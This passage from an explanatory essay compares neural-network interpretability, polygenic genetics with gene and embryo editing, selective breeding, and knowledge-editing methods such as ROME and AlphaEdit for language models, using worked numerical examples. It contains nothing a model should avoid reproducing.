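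Some of these differ very little. In one example, a neuron receives two signals, the first meaning "not both inputs are 1" and the second "neither input is 1". The neuron might be copying the first signal or computing whether at least one of the two signals is on. These readings differ only if the second signal is on and the first is off, which can't happen while the network works normally. But an edit to an earlier neuron could make it happen, and someone who had chosen the wrong reading would then predict the wrong result.

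When the researchers widened the network's inner layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations they found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several rules at once reduced the number, which suggests that the ambiguity comes partly from the simplicity of the task, since a rule with four cases excludes few explanations. Language models perform far more varied tasks, and nobody has shown whether explanations of them are equally ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues also point out that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network. Similarly, physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that use different concepts and make the same predictions.

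### Training a network to be readable

Another approach is to make networks easier to explain from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand survived, so each neuron had few connections to trace. The circuits that performed 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

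One task was to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The complete circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, attention uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model chooses. When the researchers removed everything outside such circuits, the models could still do the tasks, and when they removed only the circuits, performance collapsed. The second test matters because a circuit can be sufficient without being the only one, as the tiny network with 85 working circuits shows.

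In another task, a model had to predict whether a list should close with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues read its weights and found that it averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted, before testing, that the model would fail on very long lists, which would dilute the average, and on lists that followed a comment with stray brackets, which would inflate it. The model failed in both cases, and ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists.

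*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the weights that remain in a sparse transformer, far more than in ordinary models.

Setting more weights to zero for the sake of readability made models of a fixed size worse at predicting code. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and doubt that such models will ever match the most capable AIs.

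They therefore also tried using a sparse model to interpret an ordinary one. They trained it alongside the ordinary model, with extra layers that translated activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, that model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar attempt on another task had a weaker effect.

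### Small systems with known answers

The explanations succeeded partly because the systems were small. Nanda and colleagues could check every possible sum, and Gao and colleagues could interpret a circuit in about a day. But the chip has fewer transistors than the addition network has weights, and neuroscience methods failed on it, so small size can't be the whole reason they succeeded.

Knowing the task in detail also helped. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the rotation method because mathematicians already knew how to add angles. Jonas and Kording deliberately analysed the chip without using what they knew about adders and registers, and their methods didn't reveal these components. Each case also had a clear standard of success, whether a correct sum, the right quotation mark or an engineer's diagram.

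Someone who wants to make a chatbot more honest has to work with a much larger network, and lacks a complete description of the task and an agreed answer for every conversation. Gao and colleagues hope AI can help interpret the huge circuits that larger models would produce. They also acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

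## The human genome: from every letter to a chosen trait

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Laboratories can read all of them and change chosen ones, but biologists have no equivalent of a language model's code for working out what the letters will produce. Nobody can calculate from a person's DNA how tall that person will grow. Instead, geneticists compare large numbers of people and estimate statistically how much each letter affects height.

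### How an association study works

People's genomes are identical at most positions. A variant is a position where they differ, for example where some people's DNA has a G and other people's has an A. Everyone inherits two copies of nearly every position, one from each parent, so a person can have zero, one or two Gs at a variant like this one. A genome-wide association study tests each variant separately to see whether people with more copies of a letter tend to have more of some trait. If people with no Gs at a position average 170.0 cm in height, people with one average 170.1 cm and people with two average 170.2 cm, the estimated effect of a G is 0.1 cm per copy.

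If researchers tested 1.4 million variants and accepted any pattern that luck produces one time in 20, they would collect about 70,000 false findings. Geneticists therefore accept only patterns that luck would produce at most once in 20 million tests, so they expect less than one false finding in the whole study. They also adjust for differences in ancestry, because a letter that is common in a region where people are tall for other reasons would otherwise look as if it adds height.

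The estimated effects go into a simple formula:

trait = average + (effect 1 × copies 1) + (effect 2 × copies 2) + … + remainder

Here geneticists count copies relative to the average person. Suppose three letters have effects of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.05 cm per copy, and the average person has one copy of each. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third should be 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.05 × (−1) = 0.15 cm taller than average. Geneticists call this sum a polygenic score. A trait is polygenic if many variants influence it, most of them slightly. The remainder covers everything else, including diet, illness, chance, variants that the study missed and any effects that depend on combinations of letters.

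An artificial neuron actually computes a sum like the one in the formula. A child's body doesn't grow by adding up letters, and the formula's effects only summarise how height differed among the people studied.

### Twelve thousand variants for height

Height is a good test of the method because it is easy to measure and runs strongly in families. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined 281 studies covering 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants independently associated with height. In people of European ancestry who had not taken part, a score based on these variants explained about 40% of the variance in height. Height has a standard deviation of nearly 7 cm among adults of the same sex. Knowing the score reduces that to a little over 5 cm, so predictions will still be several centimetres off for many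 people.

The average height of a person's two parents explained about 44% of the variance in height, nearly as much as the best genetic score, which used over a million variants and explained 45%. Combining the parents' heights with the score raised this to about 55%, because the score can help to tell apart siblings, who have the same parental average.

More data of the same kind would do little to improve accuracy. When the researchers increased the number of participants of European ancestry from 2.5 million to 4 million, they found some 2,800 more variants, but accuracy rose by less than three percentage points. The variants also cluster in relevant parts of the genome. The densest cluster, with 25 separate signals, lies near *ACAN*, a gene in which mutations cause short stature. Even so, Yengo and colleagues describe working out which genes the variants act through, and how, as a "key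 bottleneck".

In people of other ancestries, the 12,111 variants explained only 10% to 20% of the variance. About three-quarters of the participants were of mainly European ancestry. The variants seemed to have similar effects in every group, so the biology of height is probably much the same everywhere. The accuracy fell mainly because parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring letters tend to stay together for many generations. An association study therefore picks up letters that have no effect themselves but sit near one that does.

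Suppose that a certain letter adds 0.1 cm to height, but the study measures only a nearby marker. In one population, 95% of the DNA copies with the marker also have the height letter, compared with 5% of the copies without it. The marker then appears to add 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.09 cm. In another population, whose ancestors' DNA broke and rejoined in different places, the figures are 60% and 40%, so the marker appears to add only 0.02 cm. Using the first estimate in the second population would therefore give poor predictions, even though the height letter has the same effect in both. Yengo and colleagues calculated that such differences, together with differences in how common the variants are, could explain up to 84% of the loss of prediction accuracy between people of European and African ancestry.

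### How much of a trait is in the letters

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers can estimate it without knowing which letters are responsible, by checking whether people who are more alike genetically are also more alike in the trait. For decades, studies of relatives gave much higher estimates than studies of measured DNA.

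*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first published online in November 2025) closed most of this gap. The study used the whole genomes of 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry in Britain, with 40 million variants, including many too rare for earlier studies to capture well. Across 34 traits, the DNA accounted for an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and rare ones 20. For height, the estimate from DNA was 71% of all variation, compared with 88% from relatives. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, a 2026 study that used some of the same British data, put the DNA estimate for height at 74%.

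According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, both sides of the argument over "missing heritability" accept the result but disagree about what it settled. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues that estimates based on comparing relatives had included some effects of environment, and notes that three recent methods all estimate average heritability at about 30%. If that is right, someone who knew the exact effect of every letter in the additive formula would still miss about 70% of the variation in a typical trait.

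We can also know that the heritability is somewhere in the genome without knowing where. On average, the individual variants that Wainschtein and colleagues could identify accounted for 31% of the common variants' contribution to heritability and 11% of the rare variants'.

### Why a good prediction is a poor list of edits

A marker that doesn't affect height can still help predict it, because the marker is usually inherited with a nearby letter that does. Changing only the marker would leave that letter as it was, and the person would grow no taller.

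The individual effects are also tiny. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) estimate that a typical height variant adds 1 mm or less per copy. If an editor finds ten positions where an embryo has two copies of the letter associated with being shorter, and changes both copies at each, the edits should add 2 cm at 1 mm per copy. If only five of the variants affect height, the gain is 1 cm. If the study also overestimated the effects by a tenth, the gain is 0.9 cm. Such overestimates can easily happen because researchers tend to notice variants whose effects chance has exaggerated. The five edits that don't affect height may still affect other traits in ways that nobody looked for.

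For a measurement such as height, mistaken edits reduce the intended change in proportion to their share of all edits. The loss can be much greater for a disease. Visscher and colleagues calculated that ten well-chosen edits could cut the risk of coronary artery disease 32-fold, but that the reduction would be less than tenfold if the top two variants were not causal.

Even a causal letter may be hard to interpret. Genes, the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, make up barely 2% of the genome, and Wainschtein and colleagues found that variants outside them accounted for more than four-fifths of the heritability they measured. Much of the DNA outside genes helps control when cells use them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* explains that the genome has hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions, where proteins gather to switch genes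 on. An enhancer may lie millions of letters from the gene it controls, with other genes in between. It may become active only in a particular kind of cell at a particular time, when the right combination of proteins is present. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at the University of Edinburgh, finds it "embarrassing" that biologists still don't know where all the enhancers are or which genes they control. A letter in an enhancer might therefore affect height only through cells in a child's growing bones, and testing adult blood would not reveal that effect.

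One variant can also affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Wainschtein and colleagues found that a single common letter change in the gene *SLC39A8* was associated with 14 of the 34 traits they tested. About 8% of the variants they identified were associated with at least two. The true share is probably higher, because they tested so few traits and required very strong evidence for each association. Editing a language model poses a similar problem, because facts can share weights.

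### Predicting what a letter does

If biologists could calculate the effect of a letter from the surrounding DNA, they could separate causal variants from their neighbours. Google DeepMind's neural network AlphaGenome is an attempt at this calculation. It takes in a million letters at once and predicts the results of thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene is in a given tissue, how cells cut and join the messages copied from genes, and which stretches of DNA are open for proteins to bind. To test a variant, a researcher runs the network twice, once with each letter, and compares the predictions, which takes less than a second.

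Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best competing model in 25 of 26 tests of variant effect prediction. In one test, it predicted whether variants known to change a gene's activity in human tissue raised or lowered that activity. With the cut-off set so that 90% of its predictions were correct, it could make predictions for 41% of these variants, compared with 19% for the previous best model.

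AlphaGenome can also suggest a mechanism. Some people with leukaemia have a small DNA insertion near a gene called *TAL1*, which drives the cancer. The network predicted that the insertion would make *TAL1* more active by creating a place for a protein called MYB to attach, as laboratory experiments had already found.

The network was much weaker at identifying which variants change a gene's activity, which is what the editor in the ten-edit example most needs to know. Given one variant that changes a gene's activity and another at a similar distance from the gene that doesn't, it scored the first higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained a second program on the network's predictions, this rose to 75%. That is useful for deciding which variants to test in a laboratory, but far too unreliable for choosing edits to an embryo.

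Avsec and colleagues say AlphaGenome is still weak on enhancers more than 100,000 letters from their genes and on differences between tissues. They had not tested it on individual people's whole genomes, on which earlier models were known to do poorly. More fundamentally, it predicts what happens inside cells, but a trait such as height also depends on how the body develops and what the person eats. Bickmore expects AlphaGenome to be useful but says data are missing on the body's many cell types and how they change during development. Biologists can run and query AlphaGenome, but it covers only the first steps between a letter and a trait.

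### Repairing one gene

Gene editing has worked best on diseases with a single known cause. In 2025 doctors used it to treat an infant with a severe form of CPS1 deficiency, a disease that affects about 1 in 1.3 million people. The liver uses the CPS1 enzyme to clear ammonia, a toxic waste product of digesting protein. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, a 2026 review, says that about half of babies with the form that begins at birth die in early infancy, even with intensive treatment.

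In this baby's *CPS1* gene, a T had replaced a C, creating a signal that stopped cells from finishing the enzyme. Doctors treated him with a base editor, a molecular tool that changes one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands. *Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine* describes how they delivered it in tiny fat particles, with a guide molecule that matched the DNA around the error. According to *CRISPR Technology*, another review, the team designed and made the treatment within six months of his birth. He received two doses, at about seven and eight months old. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine, and he got through viral infections without the dangerous rise in ammonia they can cause.

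This result comes from one patient, who still needed some medicine. But the edit required almost no guesswork, because the doctors knew which letter was wrong, what it should be, and which organ needed the repair. Restoring the enzyme was also plainly an improvement, because nearly everyone else has a working copy.

Sickle cell disease is also caused by a change to a single letter, in a gene for adult haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The first CRISPR treatment that British and American regulators approved for it doesn't change that letter. Before birth, people make fetal haemoglobin, and a protein called BCL11A later shuts off most of its production. The treatment disables an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that boosts BCL11A in developing red blood cells, so patients make fetal haemoglobin again. Other cells, some of which need BCL11A, don't depend on that enhancer,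 so in this case the complexity of gene regulation helped the editors avoid side effects.

An association study had linked common variants near the *BCL11A* gene to fetal haemoglobin, but Visscher and colleagues note that these variants have much smaller effects than the treatment. Biologists could make the larger change once they understood what the gene did. The size of a variant's natural effect is therefore a poor guide to what biologists could achieve by editing a gene they understand.

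### Editing many genes in an embryo

Visscher and colleagues asked what would happen if doctors could edit many variants at once in embryos, making changes that future generations would inherit. For each of several diseases, they took up to ten of the most important variants, assumed for illustration that all were causal, and calculated the lifetime risk for people whose copies had all been changed to the protective version.

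| Disease | Risk without editing | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

The predicted effects on diabetes and heart disease are so large partly because some protective letters are rare, so nearly everyone has two copies of the riskier letter to replace. For LDL cholesterol, five edits would lower the average by about five standard deviations, to a level below almost anyone's natural one. By contrast, Visscher and colleagues cite calculations that a couple who only chose the embryo with the best score would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation.

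Visscher and colleagues list many reasons why the real gains would be smaller. Geneticists know few causal variants for common diseases, and nobody can yet make so many precise edits safely in an embryo, though the team thinks this might become possible in about 30 years. Effects could also change with the environment or with a person's other genes, although most measured genetic variation does seem to add up simply, as the formula assumes. The team worries more about pleiotropy, in which one variant affects several traits. Some variants protect against one disease and raise the risk of another, and variants with large effects tend to be rare, which suggests that natural selection has been removing them. An embryo with an extreme combination of variants might not survive.

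One of their suggestions is to allow only combinations that already occur in living people. They estimate that about one person in two billion has all ten variants that protect against Alzheimer's disease, so a few such people may be alive today. Finding them healthy would be some evidence that the combination is safe, but it would be hard to learn much from so few people.

*Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a commentary in Nature, objects that the technology involves considerable risk and uncertain benefits. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue against any heritable editing for at least ten years, partly because they see no medical need for it. The dangers they mention include mosaicism, in which an edit reaches only some of an embryo's cells.

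Recent experiments support the concern about safety. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* describes a September 2026 study in which Dieter Egli's team used base editors on single-cell human embryos and followed them for six or seven days. In some experiments every edit succeeded and the embryos seemed to develop normally. But the editing sometimes caused unpredictable changes, and the researchers concluded that it was not safe for clinical use. The team was trying to change individual letters, and making ten or forty changes would create many more chances for damage. Even so, Undark (2026) reports that several start-ups have entered the field since 2025.

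The critics can accept the arithmetic. Visscher and colleagues show that changing a few letters could matter a great deal if geneticists had identified them correctly and could change them cleanly. Their most plausible projection involves a single variant, *APOE* ε4, which has a large and well-established effect on the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Replacing it with the protective version would cut the average risk from 5% to 2.9%. Choosing embryos without it, which clinics can already do, would cut the risk to 3.2%.

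### Changing a trait by choosing parents

Farmers were changing polygenic traits long before anyone knew what DNA was. They measured their animals and bred from the best. The breeder's equation predicts how much this will achieve in one generation:

response = heritability × selection difference

The selection difference is how far the average of the chosen parents exceeds the average of the whole herd. If a herd averages 500 kg and the breeder uses only parents that average 550 kg, the difference is 50 kg. With a heritability of 0.4, the calves should grow to an average of 500 + 0.4 × 50 = 520 kg under the same conditions. The parents' other 30 kg came from advantages they don't pass on, such as a good patch of pasture. The breeder can then choose the heaviest of the new generation and repeat. Heritability is an estimate for the whole herd, so the breeder can use the equation without knowing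 anything about individual genes.

Over many generations, selective breeding can produce very large changes. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported raising three strains of meat chicken on the same feed. Two came from flocks kept without further selection since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. At eight weeks, the birds averaged about 0.9 kg, 1.8 kg and 4.2 kg respectively. Since the feed was the same, the difference came from breeding, and breeders had achieved nearly all of it before scientists published the first chicken genome in 2004.

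Optimisation without understanding therefore works in biology too, as Belrose and Pope's argument about neural networks would suggest. Like gradient descent, breeding needs only a score, but it has no gradients to show which letters to change and must choose among the variation the animals already have.

Choosing which animals to breed also avoids the problem of markers that do nothing, so variants that are a poor guide for editing can still be an excellent guide for breeding. Cattle breeders now use scores much like those for human height to pick young bulls before they have daughters to measure. In the first population in the marker example, a bull that passes on the marker will also pass on the helpful letter 95% of the time, because his calves inherit the whole stretch of DNA. An editor who copied only the marker into another bull would gain nothing.

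Breeders still have to deal with pleiotropy. Visscher and colleagues warn that selecting for one trait over many generations can harm others. Fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, and farmers have to limit how much the parent birds eat, because those that eat freely become too heavy to breed well. In response, breeding companies also select for stronger legs and healthier hearts. This can reduce the side effects they measure, but a problem that nobody measures can keep getting worse while the birds improve on every trait in the score.

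## Rewriting one fact in a language model

Model editing means changing chosen weights of a trained model to alter a specific fact or behaviour without general retraining. If a footballer changes clubs, the model's owner knows the wrong answer and the right one, but no single weight represents the footballer's club, so the editor has to work out which weights to change and what values to give them. Gene editing, by contrast, has worked best when doctors knew which letter of DNA was wrong and what it should be.

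In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for locating and editing facts in a language model, which they named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They tested it mainly on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. That is tiny by current standards, but many later editing methods build on ROME.

### Tracing a fact through the layers

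A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers. In every layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to this list, and then a feed-forward network adds more, working on each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

To find out which activations matter for a particular fact, Meng and colleagues used a procedure they call causal tracing. They ran the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it normally completes with "Seattle":

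1. In the first run, they changed nothing and saved every activation.
2. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the third, they added the noise again but put one saved activation back, at one token and one layer, and let the model carry on from there.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the third run, the restored activation must have carried information about the answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the activation in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward networks. Restoring one of their contributions brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

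The researchers concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers look up facts about a subject once the model has read the subject's whole name. Attention in later layers then copies the result to the end of the sentence.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng and colleagues treated the second half of a feed-forward network, a single matrix of weights, as a memory. The first half turns the subject into a list of numbers, the key. Multiplying the matrix by the key gives another list, the value, which encodes the information retrieved about the subject. To change a fact, an editor therefore needs a new matrix that returns a different value for the subject's key and, as far as possible, the same values for all other keys.

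ROME computes the key for the Space Needle by running the model on the name preceded by each of 50 random snippets of text, then averaging the activations. It finds the new value by gradient descent, searching for an output that makes the model answer "Paris" while keeping its completions of "Space Needle is a" mostly unchanged. So even this method, which depends on a theory of how the layer works, needs an optimiser to find the value to write there.

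The last step is arithmetic. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a plain version of the update, where *W* is the old matrix, *k* the key and *v* the desired value:

new matrix = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ ÷ (*k*ᵀ*k*)

A two-by-two matrix can show how the edit works. The identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), returns every key unchanged, so the key (1, 1) gives (1, 1). The editor wants that key to give (3, 1) instead.

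1. The old output falls short of the desired one by (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).
2. The key multiplied by itself, *k*ᵀ*k*, is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2.
3. The first row changes by 2 × (1, 1) ÷ 2 = (1, 1), and the second by 0 × (1, 1) ÷ 2 = (0, 0).
4. The new matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1).

The key (1, 1) now gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1, as intended. The key (1, −1) still gives (1, −1), because it is at right angles to the edited key. But the key (1, 0) overlaps with the edited key, so part of the edit applies to it too, and it now gives (2, 0) instead of (1, 0). This change was unintended. The update is called "rank-one" because every row changes by a multiple of the same list of numbers, which here is the edited key.

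In a real layer, most keys overlap to some degree, so ROME adds a correction. It measures which directions the keys usually point in over a sample of Wikipedia text, summarizes them in a covariance matrix, *C*, and spreads the change along *C*⁻¹*k* instead of *k*. Suppose the key (1, 0) comes up nine times as often as (0, 1) in ordinary text. Then *C* has the rows (9, 0) and (0, 1), and *C*⁻¹*k* is (1/9, 1). To give the key (1, 1) the same new value, the first row must change by (0.2, 1.8), so the new matrix has the rows (1.2, 1.8) and (0, 1).

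The common key (1, 0) now gives (1.2, 0), which is much closer to its old value than the plain update's (2, 0). The rare key (0, 1) originally gave (0, 1) and now gives (1.8, 1), which is further off than the plain update's (1, 1). The key (1, −1), which the plain update left unchanged, now gives (−0.6, −1). Over the ten keys in the sample, the total squared error falls from 10 with the plain update to 3.6 with the correction. The correction shifts the interference to keys that seldom occur in ordinary text, but doesn't eliminate it.

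*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar view of the feed-forward network to build one from a formula. The resulting network stores a chosen set of facts without gradient descent, packs them as densely as theory allows, and lets an editor change them without retraining. A transformer can therefore hold facts in this form, although that doesn't prove that a trained one stores all its facts this way.

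ROME did well in its first tests. Meng and colleagues used it to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. One was that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the sentence was rephrased. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the facts just as reliably but cut the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. After the ROME edit, the model described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine and left the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, unchanged. Two rival methods caused the model to describe Millikan as a medical scientist too.

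The language model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both with ROME takes two edits.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

ROME edited the layers that causal tracing had picked out, and the edits worked, so the two results seemed to confirm each other. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and then tried to overwrite each fact at several layers. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact's trace is strongest.

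A stronger trace at a layer did not make a fact easier to edit there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. Tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that editors usually change, but ROME could still overwrite them. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the largest possible improvement at every layer tested except the last.

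Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7%, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. They also tested whether knowing a fact's location would be more useful for erasing or strengthening it than for replacing it. Across five versions of the task and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in the main comparisons. Tracing helped most on an artificial task that copied the tracing procedure, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

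Each layer of a language model adds to a running total. In a simplified model with three layers, a single number might decide the answer, "Seattle" if it is positive and "Paris" if it is negative. If the layers add 0, 5 and 1, the total is 6. Noise in the subject's name wipes out these contributions, and restoring the second layer's 5 recovers most of the total, so a trace would point to the second layer. But an editor can get "Paris" by making the third layer add −7 instead of 1, or the first layer add −8 instead of 0, since either change brings the total to −2. In both cases the second layer still adds its 5, but the edit outweighs it.

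Tracing measures which layer currently supplies the answer, but editing depends on which layers could change it. The sickle cell treatment described earlier also works without touching the faulty gene. Hase and colleagues suggest that overriding may explain their results, but they find it puzzling too. In a real transformer, later layers depend on what earlier ones have added, and swapping layers badly damages the model.

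Tracing still has some use, since it correctly pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works best on average. The experiments also covered only short English statements of fact, in two models that are small by current standards. But the results matter to anyone who hopes to improve a network by first finding where it stores something. The location may help explain how the network works and still be a poor guide to where to edit it.

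### The facts that should have changed too

A person who hears that Lionel Messi has moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami will also conclude that he plays in a different league. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edited models make such adjustments. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new, invented brother called Nicholas Carminowe. Four kinds of question test whether the change spreads as it should:

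- whether Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling
- what the professions of Prince's siblings are
- who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are (the founder was Prince)
- who the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson are, which was his full name

The other two kinds test whether the rest stays put, including Prince's real sister and facts unrelated to the edit.

The researchers counted only edits that had worked and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, models edited with ROME and two other methods that change weights answered an average of 38% to 66% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and set of facts. They usually answered correctly when a question used another name for the subject, but did much worse when they had to combine the new fact with something else they knew. After editing with ROME, GPT-2 correctly answered about 38% of the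 two-step questions and 26.5% of the questions that tested simple logic.

ROME also did more damage than its original tests had shown. Those tests covered facts about similar subjects, such as other physicists. When Cohen and colleagues tested GPT-2 on other facts about the edited subject that should not have changed, it got only 37.6% right. They also examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models. The model still gave its old answer in at most 27% of these failures. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer or no answer.

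Beginning the prompt with the new fact, in the form "Imagine that…", is much simpler than editing the weights, and it worked better. For the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model apparently reasoned better from a sentence in its prompt than from a fact written into a layer. But the change lasts only as long as the sentence stays in the prompt, so it is as temporary as steering, which adjusts activations while a model runs.

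ROME's way of choosing the new value probably explains part of the problem. The optimiser searches for a value that makes the model complete a particular sentence with "Paris". That value need not help the model reach other answers, such as the language spoken near the Space Needle. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) distinguishes facts a model can say from facts it can read. Its method trains the model so that the activations for a description, such as "the capital of" some country, match those for the new answer. It also keeps the activations for a few other countries unchanged.

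Ordinary training can also leave a model able to recall a fact in only one form. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, note that a model trained on "The capital of X is Y" may fail when the prompt is "The capital of X:". They gave two models identical training on new facts, all written as plain statements. One model had earlier seen other facts in five different forms, while the other had seen them only as statements. Both completed the new statements almost equally well, but they differed sharply when asked for the same facts in other ways. How well a model can use a new fact therefore depends partly on its earlier training, which an editor who changes one matrix doesn't control.

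### Testing edits as a user would

The tests in the early studies were also lenient. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions that language models had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked the questions again under ordinary conditions. Editing methods had scored about 96% on the usual tests, but six methods averaged only 38.5% under these conditions on a version of Llama 2. ROME scored 58.5%, and the best method, a form of fine-tuning, scored 61.1%.

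Two testing practices had inflated the earlier scores. The testers fed the model the correct answer token by token and checked only whether it predicted the next token, so an early mistake could not affect later predictions. They also cut the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let an edited model finish by itself, it answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics by repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. A user might tolerate the repetition, but other models went on to contradict themselves. One answered a question about April Fools' Day by saying that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. For ROME edits to Llama 3, success fell from 95.4% with the cut-off to 47.8% without it.

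### One edit after another

A model's owner will rarely want to change only one fact, and the small matrix shows why repeated edits are harder. After the plain update, its rows are (2, 1) and (0, 1), and the key (1, 0) wrongly gives (2, 0). Suppose the editor uses the same formula to make that key give (1, 0) again. The first row becomes (1, 1), which corrects the error. But the key (1, 1) now gives (2, 1) instead of the (3, 1) intended by the first edit, so the repair has undone half of that edit.

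When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to each of three models, the editing methods' average success rate fell to about 10%. With ROME it was 0.1%, and the models also answered almost no unrelated questions correctly. The fine-tuning method still got 40.5% of the edited facts right, but it preserved at most a fifth of the unrelated answers, and less than 1% in Llama 3. GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, preserved every unrelated answer but got only about 2% of the edited facts right.

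So a method can look safe because its edits don't work. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in models that handle both images and text. Accuracy had already dropped sharply after 50 edits, and the two methods that seemed most stable, one of them GRACE, preserved other knowledge but failed to make the edits.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent the damage with a stricter rule than ROME's. It takes a large sample of facts to protect, typically 100,000 from Wikipedia, and allows only edits that leave the values for their keys unchanged. In the small matrix, protecting the key (1, 0) means leaving the first column alone. The desired edit is still possible, because the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) give (3, 1) for the key (1, 1) and still return (1, 0) for the protected key. If the editor also protects (0, 1), however,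 no edit is possible, since every other key is a combination of those two. A real layer has thousands of directions, and AlphaEdit treats a direction as free if the protected keys have almost no component along it, which leaves some room for edits, but a limited amount.

Fang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The edited model rated the new answer above the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 64.4% for ROME. A ruined model that answered at random would pass about half of these comparisons, so ROME's score is more consistent with its near-total failure in the *Mirage* tests than it looks. AlphaEdit succeeded by this measure, but it did not fully protect the model's other knowledge. For similar subjects, the share of correct preferences fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

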